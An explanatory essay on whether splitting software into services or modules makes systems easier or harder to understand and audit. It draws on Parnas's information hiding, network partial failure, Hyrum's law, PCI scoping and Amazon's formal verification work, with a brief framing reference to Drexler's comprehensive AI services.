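# Are decomposed software systems easier or harder to understand and inspect?

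## What are decomposed systems, and what counts as understanding one?

Software engineers build large systems out of smaller parts. The two main ways to run such a system are as a single program, called a monolith, or as a separate program for each part, connected over a network. The networked approach was ordinary at Google by 2010, when *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described applications whose parts might come from different teams, be written in different programming languages, and span thousands of machines. A fine-grained version of the networked approach is called "microservices". *Microservices* (Lewis and Fowler, 2014) traces the term to a group of software architects who discussed it near Venice in 2011 and settled on it a year later.

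Splitting a system into shorter parts lets a team check its own part without reading the rest. But it also moves much of the system's behaviour into the messages between parts, which no single team checks. In Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, advanced AI consists of many task-focused services instead of one general agent, and such a collection might be easier to inspect than a unified system. Engineers have already made this tradeoff in ordinary software, so we can test the claim against their experience.

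### Dividing the code and dividing the program

A module is a part of a program with its own responsibility and an interface, the set of calls and guarantees that other parts can rely on to use it. A stock module in an online shop might offer one call, "reserve this many of this item", which is guaranteed either to set the goods aside or to return an error. The interface hides how the module counts the goods, which engineers call information hiding. A service is a part that runs as its own process, a running program with private memory, and other parts can reach it only by network messages. A microservice is a small service, usually with one team in charge.

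Published definitions are close to these but not identical. *Microservices: yesterday, today, and tomorrow* (Dragoni and colleagues, 2016) defines a monolith as an application "whose modules cannot be executed independently" and a microservice as a "cohesive, independent process interacting via messages". Lewis and Fowler list common traits instead of giving a formal definition. The main trait is independent deployment, which means a team can release a new version of its service without rebuilding everyone else's. In their account, services only roughly correspond to processes, since one service may consist of an application plus a database that only it uses.

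How to divide code into modules is a different decision from whether to run those modules as separate processes. Lewis and Fowler, who like microservices, acknowledge that a monolith can have good modules too, though they have seen that keeping the boundaries intact takes a lot of discipline. Engineers call such a program a modular monolith. A company can also split a program into a dozen services that communicate over a network but aren't modular, because they all write to the same database tables and all have to change together.

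In *Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications*, Ghemawat, Grandl and colleagues (2023) make the main complaint that microservices "conflate logical boundaries (how code is written) with physical boundaries". They built a framework at Google that keeps the two separate. A developer writes one program out of components, each with an interface, and the runtime decides which components share a process. The same line of code runs as an ordinary function call when the caller and the component share a process, and as a network call when they don't. Google's *Introducing Service Weaver* (2023) presented the released version as a way to write a modular monolith and deploy it as microservices.

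In *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform*, Fagbola (2026) took a platform that ran as nine services behind a shared gateway and assembled the same code into three programs. The largest holds five of the former services as modules. Fagbola ran both editions side by side in an emulated cloud, and across 47 financial workloads they produced the same observed outcomes and matching ledgers. This is decent evidence that a division into modules can survive the removal of process boundaries, although it covers only one platform and no finite set of tests can establish that every possible request behaves alike.

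The process boundaries had kept the modules' crashes and settings separate, though. In the merged edition, a single crash takes all five modules offline. The modules also share one flat list of settings, so one module's value can overwrite another's if the settings have the same name. Someone reading either module on its own would have no reason to expect that.

### One checkout, two ways

When a customer presses "buy" in an online shop, for example, the checkout fetches the contents of the cart, looks up the prices, reserves the goods in stock, charges the card and sends a confirmation email. In the service version, the checkout is one service that calls five others: cart, prices, stock, payment and email. In the monolith, the same five are modules, and the calls are function calls.

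A developer working on the monolith can click on the line that charges the card and jump to the code that does it. One search finds every place that changes a stock level. The developer can also use a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program, to stop at the start of an order, step into the payment code and look at the amounts. If the program fails partway, the error report usually lists the chain of calls that led to the failure.

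Google (2018) publishes the code for a demonstration shop built from services. Its checkout closely resembles the service version of the example here, with shipping in place of stock. The checkout service's main file is 391 lines long, and the function that places an order takes a few minutes to read. It charges the card, calls the shipping service to send the goods, empties the cart and sends the email, in that order. If the shipping call fails, the function returns an error, and nothing in the file refunds the charge. The function ignores any failure to empty the cart. If the email fails, it logs a warning and the order still goes through.

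So a short file shows a lot, including a fault that would cost a real shop money, but it does not show what happens inside the services it calls. The function that charges the card puts the amount and card details into a message and sends them to a network address, which the program reads from its settings when it starts. The code that handles the message is elsewhere, and the source alone does not show which version of it is running at that address. The debugger cannot follow the network call into the payment service either. Attaching a second debugger there may mean learning a second set of tools. In the similar demonstration shop that OpenTelemetry's *Services* lists, the checkout is in Go, the cart in .NET, the payment service in JavaScript and the email service in Ruby. Google's sample keeps its services in one repository, so a text search still covers them all. In a company whose teams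 keep separate repositories, a single search may not.

### What a network call adds to a function call

Local and remote calls can look almost the same in source code, and for decades designers of programming tools tried to make them look identical. Waldo, Wyant and colleagues at Sun Microsystems argued in *A Note on Distributed Computing* (1994) that this was a mistake, because programmers have to think about the two kinds of call differently.

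The most obvious difference between local and remote calls is delay. Course slides from the University of Washington give about 3 nanoseconds for a local function call and about 10 microseconds for a remote call inside a data centre, which is about three thousand times as long. In practice, the receiving service also needs time to do its work, and call times vary a lot. Seemakhupt, Stephens and colleagues measured more than 10,000 kinds of remote call at Google in *A Cloud-Scale Characterization of Remote Procedure Calls* (2023). For half of them, the slowest one percent of calls took at least 225 milliseconds, long enough for a customer to notice.

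Waldo and colleagues thought delay was the least fundamental difference and cared more about partial failure, where one part of a system stops and the rest carries on. Inside a single process, a function returns a result or an error, or the whole program crashes. Suppose instead that the checkout asks the payment service for £40 and gets no reply. The request may have got lost on the way. The payment service may have crashed before it charged the card, or charged it and crashed before replying, or it may just be slow. The checkout can't distinguish between these cases, and there is no central authority that could determine which one happened.

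Seemakhupt and colleagues found that 1.9% of remote calls at Google ended in an error. Nearly half of those errors were cancellations, which they suspect were mostly deliberate, as when a program sends the same request to two machines and drops the slower one. The other errors affected roughly one call in a hundred, and some of those calls were requests for things that did not exist. At that rate, a checkout that makes several calls per order and handles thousands of orders a day would still run into errors many times a day.

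A caller that gets no reply naturally tries again, which can create duplicate requests. Waldo and colleagues describe a programmer whose application kept timing out when it put jobs on a queue. The programmer made it retry until it succeeded, but then some jobs ran two, three or four times. The queue had passed rigorous tests and worked as designed. But its interface had no field for a request number, so the queue could not distinguish a repeated request from a new one, and no improvement to the code on either side could fix that. In the checkout, the same mistake would charge a customer twice. The payment company Stripe handles this problem in its interface. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the caller attaches a unique key to each operation, Stripe stores the outcome of the first request with that key, and a repeat does not perform the operation again.

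Messages can also arrive out of order. Suppose the checkout sends the stock service a request to reserve a kettle, gets no reply, and sends a cancellation. If the cancellation takes a quicker route and arrives first, there is nothing to cancel. The reservation then arrives and holds a kettle that nobody is buying. Waldo and colleagues maintained that within one process the programmer can always control the order of calls when it matters. That overstates the control programmers have over programs that do several things at once, which are notorious for timing bugs, but a single operating system can at least help coordinate such a program.

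The monolith still uses the network, because its payment module has to contact a bank, but it makes only one or two such calls where the service version makes many. The services' separate memory, however, helps anyone reading the code, because a payment service receives a copy of the cart in a message and can only send something back. In the monolith's single process, the checkout can hand the payment module a direct reference to the cart, and the payment module can then change the cart without the checkout's author knowing.

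### Four kinds of understanding

To compare the two editions of the banking platform, Fagbola had to distinguish four meanings of "correct": the editions behaved alike, they followed the bank's rules, they kept the ledgers balanced, and they gave the responses the test script expected. A system could meet one of these standards and fail another. "Understanding" a system also has several meanings, and the answer for the checkout depends on which one is meant.

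Understanding a system can mean reading its code and knowing what it does. In this sense, splitting a system into services makes the parts easier to understand but the whole harder. A new employee can gain component-level understanding of a small payment service by reading it from end to end, and because its interface is explicit, they don't need to open the cart's code. System-level understanding, such as knowing what happens when a customer presses "buy", requires reading six programs and knowing how they connect. There may be more than six, because some calls can be hidden. Seemakhupt and colleagues point out that when a service makes further calls to answer a request, only one call that takes a while is visible from the original caller.

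Predicting what the system will do under new conditions is harder, and decomposition can help or hurt. Suppose a bug crashes the email code. With services, the checkout receives an error, which the Google sample already handles by logging it and moving on. In a monolith, the same crash can bring down the checkout and everything else in the process. Now suppose the email service slows down on the day of a big sale. The sample's order function does not return until the email call does, so customers wait on orders that have already been paid for and shipped. How long they wait depends on how the email service behaves under load and on the time limits in whatever program called the checkout, neither of which is in the checkout's code. Independent releases make prediction harder still, since the services in use today may be a combination of versions that nobody has run together. Ghemawat and colleagues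 call it "extremely challenging" to reason about the interactions between all these versions.

Another kind of understanding is being able to explain a failure after it has happened. Suppose a customer complains of being charged for an order that never arrived. In the monolith, an engineer has one log and probably an error report that includes the chain of calls. In the sample shop, the order function logs that the payment went through but returns the shipping error to its caller without logging it. The engineer has to look in the shipping service's records, if it kept any, and match them to the order function's log by time or order number. Waldo and colleagues described an early case with Sun's networked file system. When one server crashed, many workstations would freeze, including some that seemed unrelated to it, and working out the chain of causes was, they wrote, "very difficult".

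Auditing means checking whether a system has some stated property, and how hard that is depends heavily on the property. One example is "the email code never sees a card number". In the service version, an auditor can look at what the checkout sends to the email service. In Google's sample, this is the customer's email address and an order record containing an order number, tracking number, shipping cost, address and items, with no card field. If the email service has no other route to the card data, such as a shared database, the audit is nearly finished. The auditor would also find that the checkout receives card numbers and passes them on. In a monolith, the email module shares memory with the payment module, so an auditor who wanted to be certain would have to examine far more code.

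Some properties depend on several services together, such as the rule that every paid order is either shipped or refunded. The payment and shipping services can each work correctly while the shop still keeps the money for a parcel it never sent. An auditor has to consider the order of the calls, every way each call can fail, and what the checkout does after each failure. A monolith with a single database makes part of this easier, because the database can treat several changes as one transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. Lewis and Fowler acknowledge that services usually do without such transactions and rely on later corrections, such as refunds. Somebody then has to check that the refund code exists, runs, and doesn't run twice.

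## Why were modules expected to make programs easier to understand?

People hoped to study large programs one part at a time before microservices split programs across networks. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) listed three benefits that programmers expected from modules: separate groups could write them with little communication, one module could be changed drastically without changing the others, and a reader could study the system one module at a time.

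David Parnas, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also hoped modules would make programs easier to understand, but he thought programmers were dividing programs in the wrong places. The systems people usually cited as troubled were already highly modular. In an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, Parnas (1971) remarked on how popular it was among programmers to praise modular programming. The textbook he quoted in its favour gave no advice on where to divide a program.

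### One index program, divided two ways

Parnas's example is a program that makes an index from lines of text, such as book titles. It takes each line and repeatedly moves the first word to the end, so "cats chase mice" also yields "chase mice cats" and "mice cats chase". Then it prints all the rotated lines in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a title under any of its words. Parnas estimated that a good programmer could write this in a week or two, so it hardly needs modules, but he treated it as a stand-in for a large project.

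He thought most programmers would give each processing step its own module. An input module reads the lines, packs them into memory four characters to a cell, and makes a table of where each line starts. A shifter makes a second table that records, for every rotated line, which line it came from and where it begins. An alphabetizer sorts that table, an output module prints the index from it, and a control module runs the other four in order. Each module is short, but they all depend on the layout of the same tables.

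Parnas based the alternative on information hiding, with each module hiding one design decision from the others. A line-storage module holds the text, and other modules reach it only through calls such as CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character c of word w in line r. No code outside line storage depends on how it packs the characters. The shifter offers similar calls, as if it held a full copy of every rotated line, whether or not it does. The alphabetizer has a call that returns, say, the fortieth line in alphabetical order. Input, output and control remain separate modules.

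Parnas then took five decisions that a programmer might want to change later and worked out where each change would land.

| Decision that might change | Modules affected if each module is a step | Modules affected if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a memory cell | Every module | Line storage |
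| Keeping a table of rotated lines instead of writing them out in full | Shifter, alphabetizer, output | Shifter |
| Sorting everything once, before printing starts | Alphabetizer and output, at least | Alphabetizer |

For the last change, Parnas gave no full count for the step-by-step version. He said only that the change would be difficult, because the output module is designed to start with a finished index.

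The comparison is convincing for these five changes, but Parnas chose them, and information hiding works best when the designer correctly guesses what will change. If the index had to handle lines containing pictures as well as characters, the CHAR call would no longer be enough, and the change would spread through the information-hiding version too.

### What Parnas claimed about reading

Parnas's argument about comprehension takes up a single paragraph. To understand the output module in the step-by-step version, a reader has to know something about the input module, the shifter and the alphabetizer, because some features of the tables make sense only given how those modules work. Parnas concluded that this version "will only be comprehensible as a whole". He wrote of the information-hiding version, "It is my subjective judgment that this is not true."

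He offered no measurements, though he reported that undergraduates had used the information-hiding design successfully in a class project. That is evidence that people can build it, but it is little evidence of whether they find it easier to read. Later experiments timed and tested programmers.

The judgment is still plausible. In the step-by-step version, the output module's code has to deal with packed characters, end-of-word markers and starting addresses, while in the information-hiding version it just calls other modules. But the step-by-step list of modules also shows what happens and in what order. Parnas deliberately gave that up, and advised designers to hide the order of processing inside a module where they could. Someone who wants to follow one title from the input to the printed page may therefore find the step-by-step version easier. Information hiding mainly helps readers understand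 individual components, which is what Parnas's paragraph on comprehension is about.

Parnas also pointed out that the two versions could use the same algorithms and memory layout, and could be identical after assembly, the stage that turns source code into machine instructions. He had a practical reason to want this, because the information-hiding version makes far more calls between modules and each call takes time. He therefore proposed a tool that would copy a module's instructions directly into the places that call it. He acknowledged that "the separation between modules may not be clear in the final code."

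Parnas's argument is therefore that modules make source code easier to read and change. It doesn't imply that they make run-time behaviour easier to understand. An engineer who measured the running program's delays, or examined its memory after a crash, could find the same thing in both versions. *Encapsulation theory fundamentals* (2008) similarly concludes that information hiding exists to benefit humans and concerns source code, which the compiled program need not resemble.

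Services, unlike Parnas's modules, still have boundaries while the system runs. We can't determine from his paper whether this helps or hinders an engineer. The paper does explain why small services are hard to read when they share database tables. Anyone reading one service has to know how the others use the tables, just as in the step-by-step index program.

### Reasoning from a contract

A reader can skip a module's code only if its interface contains the information they need. Parnas's 1971 version includes a specification for line storage, with limits on the number of lines, words in a line and characters in a word. A call to retrieve a character has to specify a line, word and position that exist. Otherwise, line storage calls an error routine, which whoever writes the calling code has to provide.

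Bertrand Meyer developed this idea into a general method. In *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992), he compared a software call to hiring a courier in Paris. The customer must provide a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no dimension over 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. In return, the courier delivers it within four hours. In software, the caller's obligation is called the precondition, and what the caller gets in return is called the postcondition.

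One of Meyer's examples is a routine that adds a node to a tree, a data structure shaped like a family tree. The precondition is that the new node exists. The postcondition is that the new node has the current node as its parent, and that the current node has one more child than before. The bug is in the caller if a call breaks the precondition and in the routine if the routine breaks the postcondition, so someone looking for the bug knows which code to read.

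Contracts make local reasoning possible, which means that a person can check one module without reading the code of the others. Suppose the online shop's stock module must be given a real item and a quantity of at least one, and must then either reserve the goods or return an error and change nothing. A person reading the checkout confirms that it sends only valid requests and handles the error. Someone checking the stock module can assume that requests are valid and confirm that the code meets its side of the contract.

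They also need to know what a call leaves alone. Logicians express this with the frame rule, which *Footprints in Local Reasoning* (2009) describes as "what permits local reasoning". In symbols:

If {p} f {q}, then {p ∗ r} f {q ∗ r}.

Here p is a fact that holds before the function f runs, and q is one that holds afterwards. The star joins facts about separate parts of memory, so r is a fact about something that f doesn't touch. For example, r could be "the cart contains two kettles" and f could charge the card. If the payment code has no access to the cart, the cart still contains two kettles after the charge. If the checkout has given the payment module a direct reference to the cart, as it can in a monolith, the rule no longer guarantees this, and a careful reader has to read the payment code to check.

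*A Calculus of Inheritance* (2026) describes the ideal as locality, which means that whatever a reader concludes from a module holds in every program that contains it. This is demanding because it covers programs that nobody has written yet. A reader can also draw such conclusions only about matters that the contract mentions. Meyer's courier has a four-hour deadline, but his tree routine has no time limit, so it could take a minute to add a node without either side breaking the contract.

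### Which properties carry over from the parts to the whole

*Concerning Predictability in Dependable Component-Based Systems* (Crnkovic, Larsson and Preiss, 2005) sorts software properties by how an engineer could predict them for a whole system. Power consumption is easy to predict because the system's total is the sum of its parts' consumption. Other properties also depend on the architecture, meaning how the parts connect. *Predicting Quality Attributes in Component-based Software Systems* (Larsson, 2004) adds the usage profile, roughly what people do with the system and how often. According to Crnkovic and colleagues, safety does not exist at the level of a component, since it depends on the system's surroundings as well as on how the parts work together.

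Timing each part of a system separately may not show how often the whole system is slow. Suppose a checkout calls five services, and each is slow on 1% of calls. If the slow calls are independent, an order has about a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of hitting at least one. If all five services are slow at the same time because they share a database, the chance is only 1%. Timing each service separately would give the same results in both cases.

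Load is a worse problem because it depends on all the callers together. A stock service might handle 100 requests a second, while the checkout and an app for warehouse staff each send it 60. It could keep up with either one alone, but together they send 120, so the queue grows by 20 requests every second. After a minute, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 12 seconds. Every request is valid and eventually gets a correct answer, but the total is too high, and that total appears in neither caller's code. Proofs about components that run at the same time have to deal with this kind of interaction explicitly.

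Ten years before Parnas's paper, Herbert Simon described a condition under which people can study the parts of a system separately. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room settles to a single temperature within hours, but the rooms still differ from each other. After several days, the whole building is at about the same temperature.

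The mathematics is ordinary heat flow. If the cubicles are all the same size, the temperature Tᵢ of cubicle i changes at a rate proportional to

Σⱼ rᵢⱼ(Tⱼ − Tᵢ),

where rᵢⱼ measures how easily heat passes between cubicles i and j. It is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that don't share a wall. Two results follow when the numbers between rooms are small enough. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, a room depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough and nobody needs readings from every cubicle.

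Simon acknowledged that "vanishingly few" of all conceivable systems have this property. He still thought it was common in nature, and that it helps explain why we can understand complex things. But he also raised the possibility of a selection effect, in which systems without this structure escape our notice because working out their behaviour would take more memory and calculation than we can manage.

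Whether software meets Simon's condition depends partly on what counts as an interaction. In Parnas's step-by-step index program, each module finishes its work before the next one starts, so control rarely passes between them. In the information-hiding version, modules call each other constantly. The step-by-step version looks more decomposable if we count calls at run time, but the information-hiding version looks more decomposable if we count what a reader of one module has to know about the others. So a design that reduces what readers have to know can increase the number of calls between modules.

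The links in software can also change strength, whereas Simon's walls always insulate equally well. While the stock service has spare capacity, the checkout and the warehouse app barely affect each other, and an engineer could study them separately. Past 100 requests a second, every extra request from one delays the other. Heat also seeps through Simon's walls gradually, but a single message can carry a wrong price unchanged from one service to another. Simon noted that telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over great distances, and computer networks do too. Konrad Hinsen, who has applied Simon's paper to software on his blog, thinks the structure it describes is not common in software and that today's development tools don't seem to support it.

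### Leaks and unpromised behaviour

The expected benefits depend on programmers hiding design decisions, and many don't. Thirty years after his original paper, Parnas wrote in *The Secret History of Information Hiding* (2002) that academics widely accepted the idea but most industrial developers did not apply it, and many thought it unrealistic. Even when an interface's designer was careful, a reader may not be able to rely on it.

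Joel Spolsky's *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002) gives the best-known of these reasons. An abstraction is a simplified view of something more complicated, such as the view an interface gives of the code behind it. Spolsky's law is that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky", so the hidden details show through sooner or later. His main example is TCP, the internet protocol that delivers messages reliably by using a less reliable protocol underneath and resending whatever gets lost. A program that uses TCP can mostly ignore the lower layer, but resending won't help if a cable is broken, and messages arrive very slowly on an overloaded network.

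Databases leak in a similar way. A programmer writes a query describing the data they want, and the database works out how to find it. But Spolsky pointed out that one query can be thousands of times slower than another with the same meaning, and then the programmer has to study the steps the interface was supposed to hide. He concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning."

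Michael Tsai replied to Spolsky within days. In *Leaky Abstractions* (2002), he argued that an abstraction is like a specification and cannot fail. Code that doesn't conform to it is wrong, and if code that does conform still gives a bad result, the programmer picked the wrong abstraction. Tsai thought Spolsky had chosen easy targets, abstractions that guarantee everything is fast and nothing goes wrong.

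Tsai is right that an interface can specify how it may fail. If a payment interface's contract states that callers may get no reply and explains how to retry safely, a reader can reason about lost messages from the contract alone. Speed is harder to specify. A guarantee that every query finishes within a second would be false for most databases, and if the contract sets no time limit, an engineer with a slow query still has to read about the internals, as Spolsky said. Even so, Spolsky accepted that abstractions let programmers deal with kinds of complexity, such as graphical interfaces and networking, that they hadn't had to deal with ten or fifteen years earlier.

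Leaks come from the code behind an interface, but the code that uses it can also cause problems. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the contract promises. *Software Engineering at Google* illustrates this with hash tables, a common way to store a collection of items. Programmers generally know that a hash table has no guaranteed order, but if the items keep coming out in the same order, someone will write code that works only in that order.

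Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #93*, from Google's library of shared C++ code, describes how engineers introduced a faster hash function, which turns a piece of data into a number. They wrote in a comment that they might change its algorithm from time to time. Other engineers' tests still came to rely on the order it produced, and some production systems used its results as permanent labels for stored data. This held back improvements to the function.

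Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule forbids a supplier from imposing conditions that are missing from the contract. Under Hyrum's law, it is the callers who add such conditions, by relying on behavior the contract doesn't promise. As a result, someone changing the hash function can't learn from its code and interface which changes are safe, and someone reading one of those tests can't tell why it passes without knowing how the hash function works. Parnas made a related mistake when he specified the order in which his shifter lists the rotated lines, though no other module needed it. He later classed this as a design error because it ruled out a shifter that produces the lines in alphabetical order. He could have corrected the specification, but with enough users that would not have been sufficient, because some of them would have relied on the order anyway.

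The law applies much less to a module with three callers, since its author can read all three. For widely used code, Google says engineers can reduce the problem but never eliminate it. Some programming languages now deliberately shuffle the order of hash table entries, sometimes every time a program runs, so that nobody relies on it. Even so, Google found code that uses the shuffled order to generate random numbers and would break if the shuffling stopped.

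## What does a service boundary make easier to check?

Running a module as its own process limits what callers can observe and access. Because each process has private memory, the checkout in the online shop can't read the payment service's variables or call its internal functions. Hyrum's law still applies to services, though, because callers can come to depend on anything they can observe in a reply, including how fast it arrives.

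Inside a single program, this separation often depends on programmers following conventions. Python programmers start an internal function's name with an underscore, but Python doesn't prevent other modules from calling it. In many languages, according to *Microservices*, "only documentation and discipline" keep callers away from a component's internals. Rust's compiler rejects code that calls another module's private functions. But even in Rust, all the modules in a process normally run with the same permissions, so any of them can open the files and network connections that the payment module uses.

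Process boundaries also have gaps, because services that share database tables can change each other's data without sending a message. O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Just Enough Microservices* describes the usual remedy, which is to put each database inside a service's boundary so that other services can reach the data only through that service's interface.

### Writing the interface down

Teams can describe the messages between services in a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields a message may contain. Software can reject any message that doesn't fit the schema, and an auditor can read it to see what a service is supposed to receive. If the email service's schema has no field for a card number, that suggests the service doesn't receive card numbers, although a careless programmer could still put one in a free-text field. Sam Newman, a consultant who writes about microservices, argued on an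 InfoQ podcast that a service without an explicit schema still has an implicit one. Someone has to work out an implicit schema by reading the code.

A schema shows what a service offers but not which parts its callers use. *Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) describes a product-search service with two callers, a marketing application and a reseller's website. Each search result includes an in-stock field, which the service has to fetch from an old and expensive inventory system. The service's team wants to drop the field and learns by asking around that neither caller uses it. But both callers check every reply against the full schema, so they would reject replies without the field.

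In Robinson's solution, each caller writes down only what it needs. The reseller's website needs a catalogue number, a name and a price, so it checks for those and ignores everything else. The callers give these lists to the search team, who turn them into automatic tests, called contract tests, and run them before each release. If the team deletes the stock field, every test still passes, but if they delete the price, a test fails and they know which caller they would have broken. Thoughtworks describes a tool that uses the same contracts to imitate either the caller or the service, so the two teams can test separately.

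In a monolith, a developer could have found every use of the stock field with one search. Services take that ability away, and contract tests partly make up for it. They also work across company boundaries, where a search can't reach. But they check only the expectations that callers write down, so they don't catch changes to the unpromised behaviour that callers also rely on, as Hyrum's law describes.

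### Controlling calls and narrowing an audit

Schemas and contract tests are mostly useful before release. While the system is running, a company can route every call through proxies, small programs that sit between each service and the network. Engineers call a set of proxies with central controls a service mesh. When the checkout calls the payment service, the proxies encrypt the message, confirm that it came from the checkout, and check whether the checkout is allowed to make the call. If the email service tried to charge a card, a proxy could block the call and record the attempt. hoop.dev, a security vendor, advertises that a mesh can do this without changes to the services' own code.

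A proxy can enforce rules about which services may call each other, but it usually has little information about whether a call makes sense. For example, Google's sample shop can keep the money for an order it failed to ship, even though the checkout has permission to make every call involved.

Controls like these matter most when an audit concerns one kind of sensitive data. Businesses that handle card payments must follow a security standard called PCI DSS, and the cost of complying depends on how many of their systems are in scope. The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, recommends assuming that everything is in scope until someone verifies otherwise. In a monolith, every module shares a process with the code that handles card numbers, so little can be excluded. With services, a company can block network connections between the systems that handle cards and those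 that don't, which the Council calls segmentation. A PCI Security Standards Council (2024) presentation lists service meshes among the tools that can help limit scope.

An audit can still be large after the program is split up. Toll, who works for the network-security company Elisity, points out that the scope also includes systems that connect to the ones handling card data or could affect their security, such as monitoring tools and staff directories. By this rule, the cart and email services in Google's sample shop would be in scope, because they connect to a checkout that handles card numbers.

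The shop could fix this by having the customer's browser send the card number straight to the payment service, which would return a token, a meaningless code that stands for the card. The checkout would then handle only the token, but it would stay in scope because it still calls the payment service. The shop could argue for excluding the cart and email services. An auditor would also need a complete list of what is running, and the PCI Security Standards Council has issued guidance on keeping one when cloud services may exist only briefly.

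### Checking one service thoroughly

Engineers can also examine a single service much more rigorously than a whole system. One example is ShardStore, which writes customers' data to disk in Amazon's S3 storage service. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* calls it a microservice, although it has about 44,000 lines of code, not counting tests. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) describe how they checked it with formal methods, which compare a program with a precise statement of what it should do.

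They considered a full proof impractical for a storage system as large and complex as ShardStore. Instead, they wrote reference models, which are much simpler programs that should give the same answers as ShardStore's components. For example, ShardStore's index keeps its entries in an elaborate structure on disk, while the model of the index is just a hash table. The models total 450 lines.

A test generates a random sequence of operations, such as storing an item, fetching it and restarting, and runs the sequence on both the component and its model. If the results differ, one of them is wrong. The team ran tens of millions of sequences before every release. To test crashes, they extended the models to specify which recent writes a crash is allowed to lose. To test operations that overlap in time, they used tools that try many orderings.

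These checks kept 16 problems out of production. Five involved ordinary operation, five crashes and six timing. Two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models.

One of the crash problems shows how obscure such bugs can be. ShardStore stores data in chunks and writes the same random identifier at both ends of each chunk to help it detect incomplete ones. Every chunk also starts with the same two-byte marker. The problem could arise if the end of a chunk spilled onto a second page of the disk and a crash wiped out only that page. ShardStore would then write a new chunk at the start of the second page. If the lost bytes of the old identifier happened to match the marker, the old chunk would look complete, and a clean-up task would accept it, skip the new chunk and make the new chunk's data unreadable. S3 keeps copies on several machines, so this alone would not have lost a customer's file.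 The developer who had planned the change that caused the problem found it by running the tests before submitting the code for review.

Two specialists spent nine months on the work and a third spent three months, and ShardStore's own engineers have since taken over most of it. The tests missed at least one bug they should have caught, because every test used such a large cache (a store of recently used data) that the code for fetching missing items hardly ever ran. A human reviewer found the bug.

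Much of this benefit came from boundaries inside ShardStore rather than from its network boundary. Bornholt and colleagues modelled the internal components one at a time, and they think a single model of the service's public interface would have caught fewer bugs. A well-organised monolith could have similar internal boundaries.

Amazon's authorization engine, which decides whether a user may perform an action, is even clearer evidence that the network isn't essential. More than 200 Amazon services use it, over a billion times a second in total, but other teams build it into their programs as part of a software kit. Its interface is one function, which takes a list of policies and a request and returns one of three answers. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues spent four years rewriting the engine and proving that the new code matched a specification (*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*).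 The proof covers every possible input, unlike ShardStore's random tests, which cover only a sample.

They then ran the old and new engines side by side on real requests and found seven kinds of mismatch, all caused by errors or omissions in the specification. In one case, the team had decided to ignore milliseconds in dates and times, but the old engine used them, and this occasionally changed the answer. The proof couldn't have revealed this, because the code did what the specification required. The team fixed the mismatches and launched the new engine after its answers had matched the old engine's on 10¹⁵ requests.

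Amazon has also applied formal proof to a boundary itself. Cloud customers often share a physical machine, and a program called a hypervisor keeps their virtual machines apart. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that Amazon moved all access to customers' data into one small component of its hypervisor. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through that component, so a proof about the component can establish that one customer's machine can't read another's private data. Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) report in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that the models and proofs total about 330,000 lines. They cover the main operations for running virtual machines but don't yet cover some others, such as managing certain devices, and they assume that the compiler and hardware work correctly.

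This is the strongest case that decomposition helps inspection. As with card numbers, the designers picked a property they cared about and arranged the system so that only a small part could violate it. Many properties can't be confined this way; for example, no single service in the shop can guarantee that every paid order is either shipped or refunded.

### What checks on the parts can miss

Checks that cover many services are much rarer. *Vision* (2025) reports little to no work on formally verifying the application code of microservice systems. Bornholt and colleagues checked ShardStore, one of hundreds of microservices in S3, and left its speed and availability to other kinds of testing.

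Amazon does check some designs that involve several communicating parts. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes P, a language in which engineers model a system as simple machines that exchange messages. The S3 team used it to find several design errors before changing how S3 keeps its data consistent. Another tool checks logs from the running system for behaviour that the P model doesn't allow. But Brooker and Desai say the tools for understanding behaviour that emerges at scale, including overloads that sustain themselves, are "still in their early stages".

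Two services can also pass their own tests and still interpret a message differently. If the search service sends prices without tax and the reseller's website treats them as including tax, a contract test that looks for a price will still pass. A lecture at Saarland Informatics Campus describes this as a class of failure in cloud systems whose root cause isn't confined to one system.

Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, found a disagreement of this kind in his own restaurant's payment software, which keeps the till, the card terminal and a payment company's systems in agreement. He audited it using a model with so few distinct states that a program could examine every one in under a second. He found seven gaps in how the software handled failures. Nearly all had the same root cause, and the fix was to leave a record whenever the software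 gave up on a payment that might still go through.

But the audit relied on an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's interface. A single experiment with the company's real test system showed that its replies weren't structured the way the software required, so a whole sequence of recovery steps could never run. More tests with the emulator wouldn't have helped, because it was built on the same wrong assumption. Fagbola also found four defects that appeared only when the parts of the merged banking platform ran together, and that compiling the code could not have caught. One of them left a module without the framework it needed to identify users.

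A service can fail without its monitor detecting the failure. Companies often monitor a service by sending it a small test message every few seconds, and they replace it with a spare copy if it doesn't answer. Suppose the payment service can answer the test message without using its database. If it loses its connection to the database, every charge fails, but the service still answers the test message and so isn't replaced.

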